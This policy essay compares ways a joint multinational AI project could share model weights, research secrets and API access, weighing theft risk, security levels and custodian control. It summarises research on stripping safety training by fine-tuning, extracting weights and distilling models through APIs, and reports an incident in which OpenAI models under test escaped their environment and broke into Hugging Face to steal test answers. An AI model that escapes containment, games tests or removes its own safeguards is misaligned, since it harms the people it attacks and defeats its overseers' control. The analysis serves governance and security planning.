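# Tiered access to model weights and research secrets in a joint AI project

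## What a joint AI project would have to share

In a joint AI project, several states pool money, chips and researchers to train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The usual argument for such a project is cost. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost about $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the chip cluster used for it will cost three to four times as much. They doubt that any mid-sized economy could sustain that spending alone outside wartime.

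The members of a joint AI project would own the trained model together, so they would have to decide which of them may hold it, use it, alter it or learn how to build the next one. This is harder than splitting the costs. Proposals for joint projects differ widely on the question, and some barely address it. It is difficult partly because "the model" refers to several things, and sharing each has different consequences.

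### What training produces

A language model begins as a huge set of random numbers. Training software feeds it text, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers so that later predictions are more accurate. Further rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that can add a skill or remove a safeguard.

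The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, make up a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Every copy works as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. If a member breaks the rules or leaves, the others can demand that it delete the weights, but they have no good way of confirming that it did. Hardware limits how useful a copy is. Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% in late 2025 and the EU's at 5%, so a full copy would be worth much more to some members than to others.

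Training also produces code, including the programs that run a training job across thousands of chips and those that serve the finished model to users. Code is as easy to copy as weights, but it can't produce a model without data and chips. Most of the data comes from the public internet. The expensive part is the material that experts write or label by hand. Members may also own datasets, such as public records, that they would never give to a foreign laboratory. Federated training lets them contribute these datasets without moving them. Each site trains on its own data and sends only its updated weights to a central site, which merges them with the other sites' weights.

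Research secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how to build such a model: training methods, data recipes and the results of failed experiments. Knowing which expensive ideas don't work lets a newcomer skip them. Abecassis and colleagues observe that leading laboratories rely on trade secrets far more than on patents, because a patent would reveal the technique. Secrets are held in documents and also in people's heads, where encryption can't protect them. The governance researcher Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), gives the standard cautionary example of Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Germany with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Secrets probably also keep their value longer than weights, because a stolen method may still help build the next model after better models have overtaken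 a stolen one.

The last thing a joint project would have to share is the running service. Most users of a frontier model never touch its weights. They send queries through an API (application programming interface) to machines that someone else operates, and receive only the answers. In a joint project, the operator would be the custodian, the body that holds the weights and runs the model for the members. Because the custodian can refuse a request, keep a log or close an account, the service is the only product of training that a project can reliably take back. But the custodian can also cut off a member that has done nothing wrong. Abecassis and colleagues make this complaint about foreign commercial models, whose providers can restrict, degrade or end access.

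Training and running a model also differ in how their costs grow. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion piece to the Blueprint, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, but printing costs grow with the number of readers. The piece concludes that countries should share the cost of training and then run the model separately for their own citizens and industries. Running it separately means the weights, in some form, have to leave the place where the project trained them.

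### The main proposals

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined an early version of the idea, a public-private partnership called the "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop advanced systems and spread access to them. They noted that the Collaborative might be unable to distribute its best systems widely, because a model that helps to discover drugs may also help to invent dangerous chemicals.

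Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and AI companies. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, which has tiers of partners, rather than CERN, the European physics laboratory that most such plans cite, because CERN's work has little military use. The US government would make the main decisions after consulting the other partners, and the chips would be in the United States. Members would get access through either a central API or a secure transfer of the weights to licensed bodies in each country.

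The philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is modelled on the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), nine founding states would contract development out to companies and ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. Outside states that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted API access. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions,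 while the United States would control day-to-day decisions. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress that it does not intend to pursue further.

The Oxford Blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a joint project for "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and chips but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. The project would not include the United States. Its members would build a few core facilities, share costs and benefits, and let appointed leaders act quickly under member-state oversight.

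*CERN for AI*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European project with €35 billion in funding over three years. The project would have one hub for researchers and up to five for computers, and would be open to partnerships with like-minded countries outside the EU. On access, the paper calls for openness where responsible and security where necessary.

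Project Tapestry goes furthest towards openness. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 to train an open base model across many countries by the federated method. Partners keep their data and own what they build on the base model. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page reports a first result from 1 September 2026, when four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving any training data. It also reports that halving the number of times the sites merged their weights, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse, and that the better-equipped Indian site finished early after receiving only a couple of updates from its Australian peer. An attempt to train a frontier model will come in summer 2027 at the earliest, if enough computing power, data and money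 are available. So far Tapestry has shown in a small run that sites can train a model together without moving their data, but it is still far from showing that the method can match a frontier laboratory.

Much of the disagreement between these plans comes from different expectations about how dangerous the model will be. Belfield and MacAskill treat it as a strategic asset that spies will target, so they protect the weights with guards or locks. The AI Alliance treats it as infrastructure that no single country should control, and a locked model would be useless for that purpose.

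In a note to the Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to license the models, deploy them from a central body with access for members, release them openly, or combine these. They assume licensing only for illustration. It is reasonable to leave this choice to sovereign states, but it affects whether members get the guaranteed access and protection from coercion that the memo promises. A licence that includes a copy of the weights would partly deliver both, but a licence to use a service run in another member's territory would leave the holder with a milder form of the dependence that the project is supposed to end.

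### What states had agreed by December 2026

The closest thing to a real joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched only days ago, on 2 December 2026. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's statement, describes it as a pool of public computing capacity and private investment for a research laboratory. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will work on frontier models, has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years.

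That is a lot of money for research but not much for building frontier models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a French news report, gives the computing budget as 100 million GPU-hours a year. If the figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running around the clock, while each of the large European data centres in the Blueprint's plans would hold more than 100,000. The same summary describes EFAI as an open laboratory for untried designs, such as models of the physical world. So seven states have agreed to do frontier research together, but on a much smaller scale than the projects described above, and they have no weights to divide yet. An open laboratory may publish what it makes, which would settle the access question by giving everyone access.

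Other agreements and initiatives of 2026 concern rules, money or machines:

- In July, 29 countries, among them Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes its aims as cooperation and global governance.
- The EU offered companies €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories", or large AI data centres, as Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported.
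- Nineteen EU countries started an industrial AI programme worth over €10 billion, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*.
- The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, covered the appeal.

On these accounts, none of the four commits its participants to a frontier model that they would own together.

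### Four tests

Each way of sharing has to answer to four demands, and a measure that helps with one often hurts another.

Buy-in is a member's willingness to join, pay and stay, which depends on what the member receives and how far it can rely on receiving it. Belfield expects allies and companies to refuse to invest without some insight into the project and clear terms of access, and to leave if the project goes badly wrong. The strongest member has to want the deal too, and Belfield concedes that the US government may not want to share the benefits at all.

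Verification means that members can check which models the project trains, who uses them and for what. This would be slightly easier in a joint project, which, according to Belfield, would have to tell its own members when a training run begins, how long it will last, and how much computing power and which datasets it will use.

Speed covers how fast the project can train, improve and deploy its models. Security slows all of this down. Belfield writes that under government-grade protection, staff work in windowless rooms without personal phones, undergo intrusive vetting and need permission to travel to conferences. Many good researchers would rather work elsewhere. Spreading the work among members also slows training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train with federated training.

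Proliferation risk is the chance that weights or research secrets reach parties outside the project, or that a member uses them against the project's rules. More members mean more people to bribe, blackmail or recruit. Belfield accordingly ranks an allied project as less secure than a purely national one but more secure than a private one. Forethought lists the larger number of actors among the drawbacks of an international project.

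### How well developers protect weights

A common yardstick for the security of weights comes from the research organisation RAND, where Sella Nevo and colleagues published five security levels in 2024. The levels rise with the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or go after whatever target is easiest.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
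- SL4: the standard operations of leading cyber powers.
- SL5: the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

A joint project would attract state spies from the start, so it would need SL4 or SL5. In September 2024 Belfield judged that no company had reached even SL3, and thought companies unlikely to reach SL4 or SL5 unless governments required it of them and their competitors and helped them get there. At least some developers have tightened their defences since then. Abecassis and colleagues point to Anthropic, which in 2025 released its Claude Opus 4 model under "ASL-3" protections because it could no longer clearly rule out the risks that call for them, such as help with biological weapons. But ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and does not translate into a RAND level, so it is unclear how far the leading developers have moved up RAND's scale since 2024.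 A plan like MacAskill's, which hands development to such companies, would start from whatever security they have.

The scale rates only the protection of weights, so a developer at SL5 could still lose its research secrets when an employee changes jobs. In a joint project, every additional site with readable weights has to meet the same level as the first, because a thief needs only one copy.

### The options for access

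The rows in the table are ordered roughly from most sharing to least. How much of the research to share is a separate decision, and a project could combine any row with a system that sorts findings by sensitivity.

| Option | What a member gets | Where the weights sit |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The weights, along with everyone else | Anywhere |
| Full copy | The weights, to run and alter | With every member |
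| Sealed copy | A working model that it can use but not read | On members' territory, inside protected machines |
| Split custody | A say in whether anyone unlocks the weights | In encrypted form; a set number of members must agree to unlock them |
| API-only access | Answers to its queries | With the custodian |
| Audit without the weights | Evidence about the model and its use | With the custodian |

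## Giving every member a full copy of the weights

Under full sharing, every member receives the finished weights in readable form. Each member can run the model on its own machines, inspect its internals, and fine-tune it for its own purposes. It can also keep the copy, even if it leaves the project or the others expel it. Unlike in an open release, members promise not to pass the weights on. A full copy doesn't include the research secrets. A member can see the network's architecture, but the weights contain no list of the training data or failed experiments. A member could therefore use and adapt the model without knowing how to train its successor.

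### The case for full copies

The main attraction of full copies is that nobody can switch off a member's model. In July, Stanciuc reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyber operations, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A copy on a member's own territory would keep working through a dispute over access. But if the project withholds the next model, the old copy soon falls behind. The member also still needs chips, which it probably has to import.

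A member with the weights can also test the model without asking anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has depended on developers' permission. In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers to stop giving the institute early access, and Anthropic restricted the institute's work on Claude Mythos 5.1. Washington reversed the request in October, according to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Holding the weights also allows tests that ordinary users can't run, such as fine-tuning the model to check for abilities it doesn't normally show. But testers could do the same work on the custodian's premises if the custodian allowed it.

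With a full copy, a ministry can also run the model at home instead of sending medical records or military plans abroad. Belfield adds that running the model at several sites could be more efficient and give users faster answers. A sealed copy would offer the same benefits.

If every member had a full copy of the weights, no government could dominate its partners by holding the only copy, or threaten to withdraw access in an unrelated dispute. The members would still not be equals, since those with more chips could run many more instances of the model.

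Members can test the model and use local data under other arrangements, so the main argument for full copies is independence. Partners can take the model away from a member unless the member has a readable copy that it is allowed to keep.

### Licensed copies and the uranium comparison

In Belfield's more restrained version, the weights would go to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. These bodies would fine-tune the model for particular uses and sell or provide API access in their own countries. Inspectors from an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would check that they didn't copy the weights, pass them on, or fine-tune the model in ways that gave it dangerous abilities.

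Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to nuclear power stations, where IAEA inspectors make sure that nobody diverts it. He notes that it also resembles President Eisenhower's early proposal for a "nuclear bank", an international body that would have held fissile material itself. That proposal eventually led to the IAEA.

The comparison works for the delivery but much less well for the inspection. Nuclear inspectors know how much fuel arrived, can count and weigh it, and can estimate how fast the reactor uses it up, so they can detect a shortage if someone takes a substantial amount. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so no stocktaking will reveal it. Reactor fuel also needs much more enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, which takes equipment and time, whereas the weights are already the finished product.

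Inspectors could monitor outgoing data instead. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, points out that weights are unusually easy to defend in one respect, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers and moving them out unnoticed is hard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, accordingly calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, an uncompressed two-terabyte file would take about 185 days to transfer.

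Such a narrow link would suit a laboratory or a ministry better than a national service. One megabit per second is enough for roughly 300 people at a time if each receives about 400 characters a second. A link for 300,000 people could carry the whole file out in under five hours, so the operator would need other ways to detect a theft.

Monitoring what leaves the building also works better against a dishonest company than against the state that hosts the machines. A government can send in its own engineers to remove the drives. Inspectors might notice and raise the alarm, but the government would already have its copy. The other members could still withhold hardware. Under another part of Belfield's plan, states without an approved system of AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips. That would make a misused copy less valuable over time, though it would do little about the chips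 already in the country.

### How the chance of a leak grows with the number of sites

Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from any one site in a year. The 5% is illustrative, and the real figure could be much lower or higher. If *p* is the yearly chance of theft at each site, *n* is the number of sites, and thefts at different sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

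If each site has an independent 5% chance of theft per year, then nine sites, one for each founding state in MacAskill's plan, have a yearly chance of at least one theft of 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%. Over two years that rises to about 60%. To bring the yearly total back down to 5%, each site would need a risk of about 0.57%, roughly a ninth of the original.

Real sites would be neither independent nor equally secure. The table gives the result under several other assumptions.

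| Assumed yearly chance of theft | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One site at 5% | 5% |
| Nine independent sites at 5% | 37% |
| Nine sites at 5%, including a 2% chance of a break-in that opens all of them | 26% |
| Eight sites at 5% and one at 20% | 47% |
| Eight sites at 1% and one at 20% | 26% |
| Nine sites at 1% | 9% |

Shared flaws lower the total risk of theft. If every site runs the same faulty software, one attack can open all nine, but the thief needs only one copy and gains little from the other eight. If every possible theft came from a shared flaw, nine sites would be no riskier than one. But identical systems also make each flaw more rewarding to look for, so attackers may try harder and raise the 5%. A shared flaw would also let them sabotage every member's model at once. IAPS warns of attackers who tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before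 installation, and members that buy from the same suppliers would share that risk.

Uneven security raises the project's overall risk of a leak. If eight sites cut their risk from 5% to 1% but the ninth stays at 20%, the project still has a 26% chance of a leak. Bringing the ninth site down to 5% would then reduce that to about 12%. These figures probably understate the risk, because a spy agency can look for the weakest site and concentrate on it. IAPS expects data centres outside the West to be especially vulnerable.

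Attackers may also get in through a supplier. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. In its first notice, after the earlier break-in, the company said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. In the second, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, then used it to reach those machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). By 10 November, Fireworks had disclosed that the intruders had reached incomplete model weights belonging to some customers (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). These were criminals after money, whom RAND's scale places well below the state agencies that a joint project would have to keep out. A member that rents machines from a cloud company should therefore count that company as part of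 its site.

These calculations do not cover a member that breaks the rules itself, since it already has the weights and does not need to steal them.

### What fine-tuning does to the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing, which makes a theft more dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older large open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

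Removing a model's safeguards also takes little data. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is software for measuring how dangerous an open model becomes without its safeguards. Its dataset for removing them pairs 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and reserves 20 more requests for testing the result. The subjects include biological weapons and market manipulation.

Honest members could weaken the safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests covering many kinds of tampering, cites several experiments in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes made a model's refusals less reliable. A health ministry that trained its copy on ordinary medical records might get a more useful model that also refuses fewer harmful requests. Each member would have to repeat the safety tests after every such change, and the other members would have to trust that it had done so.

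Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines five of these defences and reports that simple attacks can defeat them. One experiment compares how often attacks succeed against each protected version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. An extra layer of protection made one defence, TAR, more robust than the others. A lasting safeguard may still be possible for a frontier model, which is far larger than the one in that comparison, but a joint project can't plan on having one.

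*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that withholding the weights doesn't solve the problem. It cites a 2024 experiment in which ten examples, costing under $0.20, compromised the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. This is a fair warning to any custodian that plans to let members fine-tune a central model. But a custodian can refuse to offer fine-tuning, screen the training data and delete an altered model, and it loses these options once members hold the weights. *TamperBench* also describes harmful training data that gets past screening, but a custodian that discovers the problem later can still shut the model down.

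A full copy also helps its holder attack the same model elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may use open weights to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, which are harder to study from outside. In a joint project, all members would have the same model, so someone who stole one member's copy could search it for weaknesses and then try them on the other members' services.

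### The cost of securing every site

Bringing every site up to SL4 or SL5 would reduce these risks, and most of the published planning concerns SL5. Thiergart and colleagues design for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design requires that the machines holding the weights have no connection to outside networks, and that each protected group of machines, or "weight enclave", fit inside a single facility. Every member with a copy would therefore need at least one enclave of its own. Fine-tuning would have to happen inside it, using only code that staff had tested and signed beforehand, so members could still alter the model but would have much less freedom to experiment.

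In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities for the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars, and writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. Multiplying that figure by nine would overstate the total cost, because the members' sites would only run and fine-tune the model, while Nevo's programme includes facilities large enough for frontier training. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

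Smaller sites of this kind may be feasible sooner than Nevo's essay implies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that only run finished models, and concludes that builders could start now with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A member that accepted those limits would have a secure model at home but would lack the freedom to inspect and alter it that defines full sharing.

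Delay might be as harmful as the expense. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and warns that they can't add some features, such as the construction of the building, at short notice. Most countries' data centres would therefore need rebuilding, while planned ones, such as the EU's gigafactories, could include the features from the start. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay to an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States would cost more than $500 million over the site's life. If nine such sites each lost a year, the total would exceed $4.5 billion. The figure would vary by country, but it is large compared with the €1 billion of initial funding for EFAI, Europe's new research laboratory.

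Vetting staff is a further difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people thoroughly enough for SL5 without help from governments. Nine governments would have to agree on the vetting and then trust each other to carry it out. Close allies have done this before, and Belfield points to the highly sensitive intelligence that the United States shares with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A wider membership would have less of that experience to build on.

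A member that protects its copy of the weights well gains little if its partners don't protect theirs. Anthropic has made a similar argument about competing companies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now says that some of its earlier safety commitments make sense only if others match them. A joint project could handle this problem better than a market does by withholding the weights from each site until it passes inspection, so the slowest members would wait longest for their copies.

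### Concentrated power and rival projects

Supporters of full sharing can answer that comparing it with a single well-guarded copy overstates all of these risks. States that can't get a copy may build their own models. Each rival project would have weights and research secrets that could be stolen or leaked, and it would train its models outside the joint project's rules.

The Manhattan Project is a precedent. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but had no say in its decisions, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952. Belfield thinks that allies excluded from an American AI project could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he says they might not, because East Asian allies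 depend on the United States for their defence and a project without it would be everyone's second choice. The Oxford Blueprint has since set out a detailed plan for such a project, but by its own estimates a single leading training run would cost far more than EFAI has to spend.

The reply is weaker than it sounds if only leaks are counted. If refusing to share led to two rival projects, there would be three sites in total. At a 5% yearly risk each, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 14%, compared with 37% for nine copies. The two rivals would each need a yearly risk of nearly 19% to raise the three-site total to 37%, which is possible for projects built in a hurry with less money. Rivals might also race each other and cut short their safety tests, a risk these figures don't include.

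The argument about power is harder to dismiss. If the joint project absorbed the leading companies' work, as Belfield suggests it eventually might, the number of independent frontier efforts in the West would fall from perhaps four to one. Whoever controlled the custodian would control the only frontier model among the allies. Belfield wants legislatures and courts to oversee such a project, but these would mostly be the leading state's. Full copies would give the other members a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour.

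Whether giving every member a full copy is worth the risk of theft depends on what a thief could do with the model. If the greatest danger is that one government dominates the rest, members might reasonably accept a high chance of theft, since newer models will soon overtake the stolen one. If the model could help a small group make a biological weapon, the stolen copy would stay dangerous however old it became. Sharing models only after a delay would reduce the danger of domination more than the danger of biological weapons.

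The reply also applies to some members more than others. Giving a copy to a state that could build its own frontier model may prevent a rival project. Giving one to a state without the chips or researchers to do so would add a site to defend without preventing a rival project. However, that state may have the most to fear from being cut off.

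## Keeping the weights in one place and giving members API-only access

A member with API-only access can use the model for most of the purposes a full copy would serve, as long as the custodian allows those uses and the connection works.

### The path of a query

Suppose an official in a member's trade ministry asks the model to find the weak points in a draft negotiating position. The query starts on the ministry's network, where the ministry can record it, remove names or block it. The ministry's software then encrypts the text and attaches a key that identifies the account. Telecoms companies and any agency that taps the cable can see the sender, the recipient and the amount of data, but they can't read the query.

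The custodian's machines have to decrypt the text, because a model of this size can't practically work on encrypted text. A gateway verifies the key and the ministry's quota, and can reject the query before it reaches the model. A classifier, usually a smaller model that recognises dangerous requests, then checks the query and can block it or flag it for a person to review. The main model may also refuse to answer.

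If the model answers, another classifier can check the answer and stop it partway. The custodian can also hold back the model's reasoning, the working text it writes before the answer. The reply goes back encrypted, but the question and answer may stay in the custodian's logs. The custodian's security staff can search those logs, and the host state's courts or intelligence agencies may be able to demand them.

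The trade ministry has therefore shown its negotiating position to the custodian and perhaps to the host state, which may be on the other side of the talks. The custodian could promise to keep no logs, but then it would lose much of its ability to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that abusing such no-retention arrangements was one way researchers tied to hostile states got around the company's controls. Chips that hide data from the machine's operator could help, but a filter would still have to read the text somewhere.

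### Grades of structured access

This approach is called structured access. Toby Shevlane, a governance researcher, set it out in *Structured access* (2022) as an alternative to publishing models. The developer keeps control of the model and lets others use it without giving them a copy, limiting what they can do and learn. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits an access decision into three choices: which part of the model to share, with whom, and for what uses. A custodian could make these choices separately for each member, or for each ministry within a member's government.

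Four grades of access are possible without handing over the weights:

- Plain queries: the member gets answers from a model with all its safeguards on.
- Queries with safeguards lifted: vetted users get answers that the service would refuse to others, for example about how a computer virus works.
- Fine-tuning through the API: the member sends training examples, and the custodian trains a separate version and keeps the altered weights.
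- Access to internal values: the member sees numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer, such as the probability of each possible next word.

Fine-tuning could matter a lot to small members. Kembery and colleagues point out that people who rely on a model for a less common language lose most when they can't adapt it. Internal values mainly interest researchers and auditors.

More access generally means more risk, but the grades of access can't be ranked neatly by risk. Kembery and colleagues warn that someone with access to one part of a model may be able to use it to work out another part.

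### One site, one set of logs, one update

Keeping the weights in one place means the project has only one site to defend. Under the previous section's illustrative figures, the yearly chance of theft is 5%, compared with 37% for nine independent copies. The project can also spend its money for SL5 protection on a single facility.

However, a facility that served every member would need a fast connection to the outside, so the custodian could not rely on a slow link to stop someone from copying the weights out and would have to check what leaves the site.

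The second gain is that the custodian can watch for misuse and stop it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model running on someone's own machines may be impossible to monitor. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but the group had already copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Monitoring therefore tends to limit the damage from misuse rather than prevent it.

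The custodian can also update the model quickly. If someone finds a way around a safeguard, the custodian can fix the central model and every member has the repaired version at once. With nine full copies, nine operators would have to install the fix, and some might not want it. The drawback for members is that the model can change without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues observe. A health ministry could spend months testing a diagnostic tool and then find that it behaves differently.

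The custodian could keep older versions running for such users, but old versions often have weaker safeguards. Anthropic found a researcher using its older and smaller models for work on bird flu that the safeguards on its stronger models would have blocked. A fixed notice period before each change, except for urgent security fixes, would be a reasonable compromise.

### What the custodian learns about its members

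Anyone who can read the logs to detect misuse can also learn a great deal about honest users. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports and deliberately kept the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague. Anthropic still worked out what the research covered and that it belonged to a national programme.

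Anthropic argues that providers will increasingly see threats that even governments can't. This is useful when the user is dangerous. But those researchers were trying to hide, whereas a member government would sign in under its own name and send far more queries. A custodian could probably learn from a few months of those queries which technologies a member is working on, which weapons it worries about and what it plans to say at the next summit.

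A user of a hosted service also can't see where a query goes after it arrives. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories sent their customers' prompts to Claude, an American company's model, and passed off the responses as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data.

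Members would probably respond by keeping their most sensitive work off the service. That would protect their secrets, but it would make API-only access least useful to defence and intelligence agencies, which may be the users that persuaded a government to join.

### When the custodian's filters get it wrong

A custodian that can block harmful uses can also block legitimate ones. This happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems through a malicious dataset, and its security team wanted a model to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

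The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own machines. The work took hours rather than the usual days, and the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, stayed inside the company.

OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models. The company had been testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and the models had broken out of the test environment to steal the test answers from Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had models that would carry out an attack, while Hugging Face couldn't get a commercial model to read the evidence of it. OpenAI afterwards added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security teams.

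OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the models could do the work, but the request was refused because the provider could not confirm that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems. OpenMined is a non-profit that promotes its own system for controlling data, but its diagnosis seems right. It is also encouraging for a joint project, because a custodian knows its members and could approve their security teams before an emergency.

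Filters can also fail to block dangerous work. Anthropic describes two projects that used Claude to redesign toxins, ostensibly for medicine. Its filter largely didn't hinder them because the company had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that filtering can't reveal a user's intent in such work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

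Both cases point to the second grade of access, where the user's identity matters more than the wording of the request. But someone then has to decide which users to trust. For a company, that is a commercial decision. In a joint project, the custodian might have to tell a member that its defence ministry doesn't qualify, and identity checks won't settle a dispute over whether the ministry's purpose is acceptable.

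Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines, though it wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Members with API-only access could do the same fairly cheaply. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips needed to run DeepSeek v3, a leading open model in early 2025, cost about $256,000. This backup model would be weaker than the project's own, but it would also be useful if the whole service stopped, as in the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models.

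### What leaks through the answers

Keeping the weights in one place does not fully protect the model's capabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that even a small part of the weights can be recovered through an API. Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries, and learned the internal width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder.

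The final layer is only a small fraction of a model and isn't enough to run it. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson and colleagues recovered further information about the output layers of small models, but judged their technique infeasible for models as large as commercial ones. These attacks need the API to return more than plain text, so a custodian can largely prevent them by letting only a few trusted researchers see internal values.

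Distillation is much harder to prevent because it needs only the model's responses. A developer collects responses from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability even though the weights never leave the custodian. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

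Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

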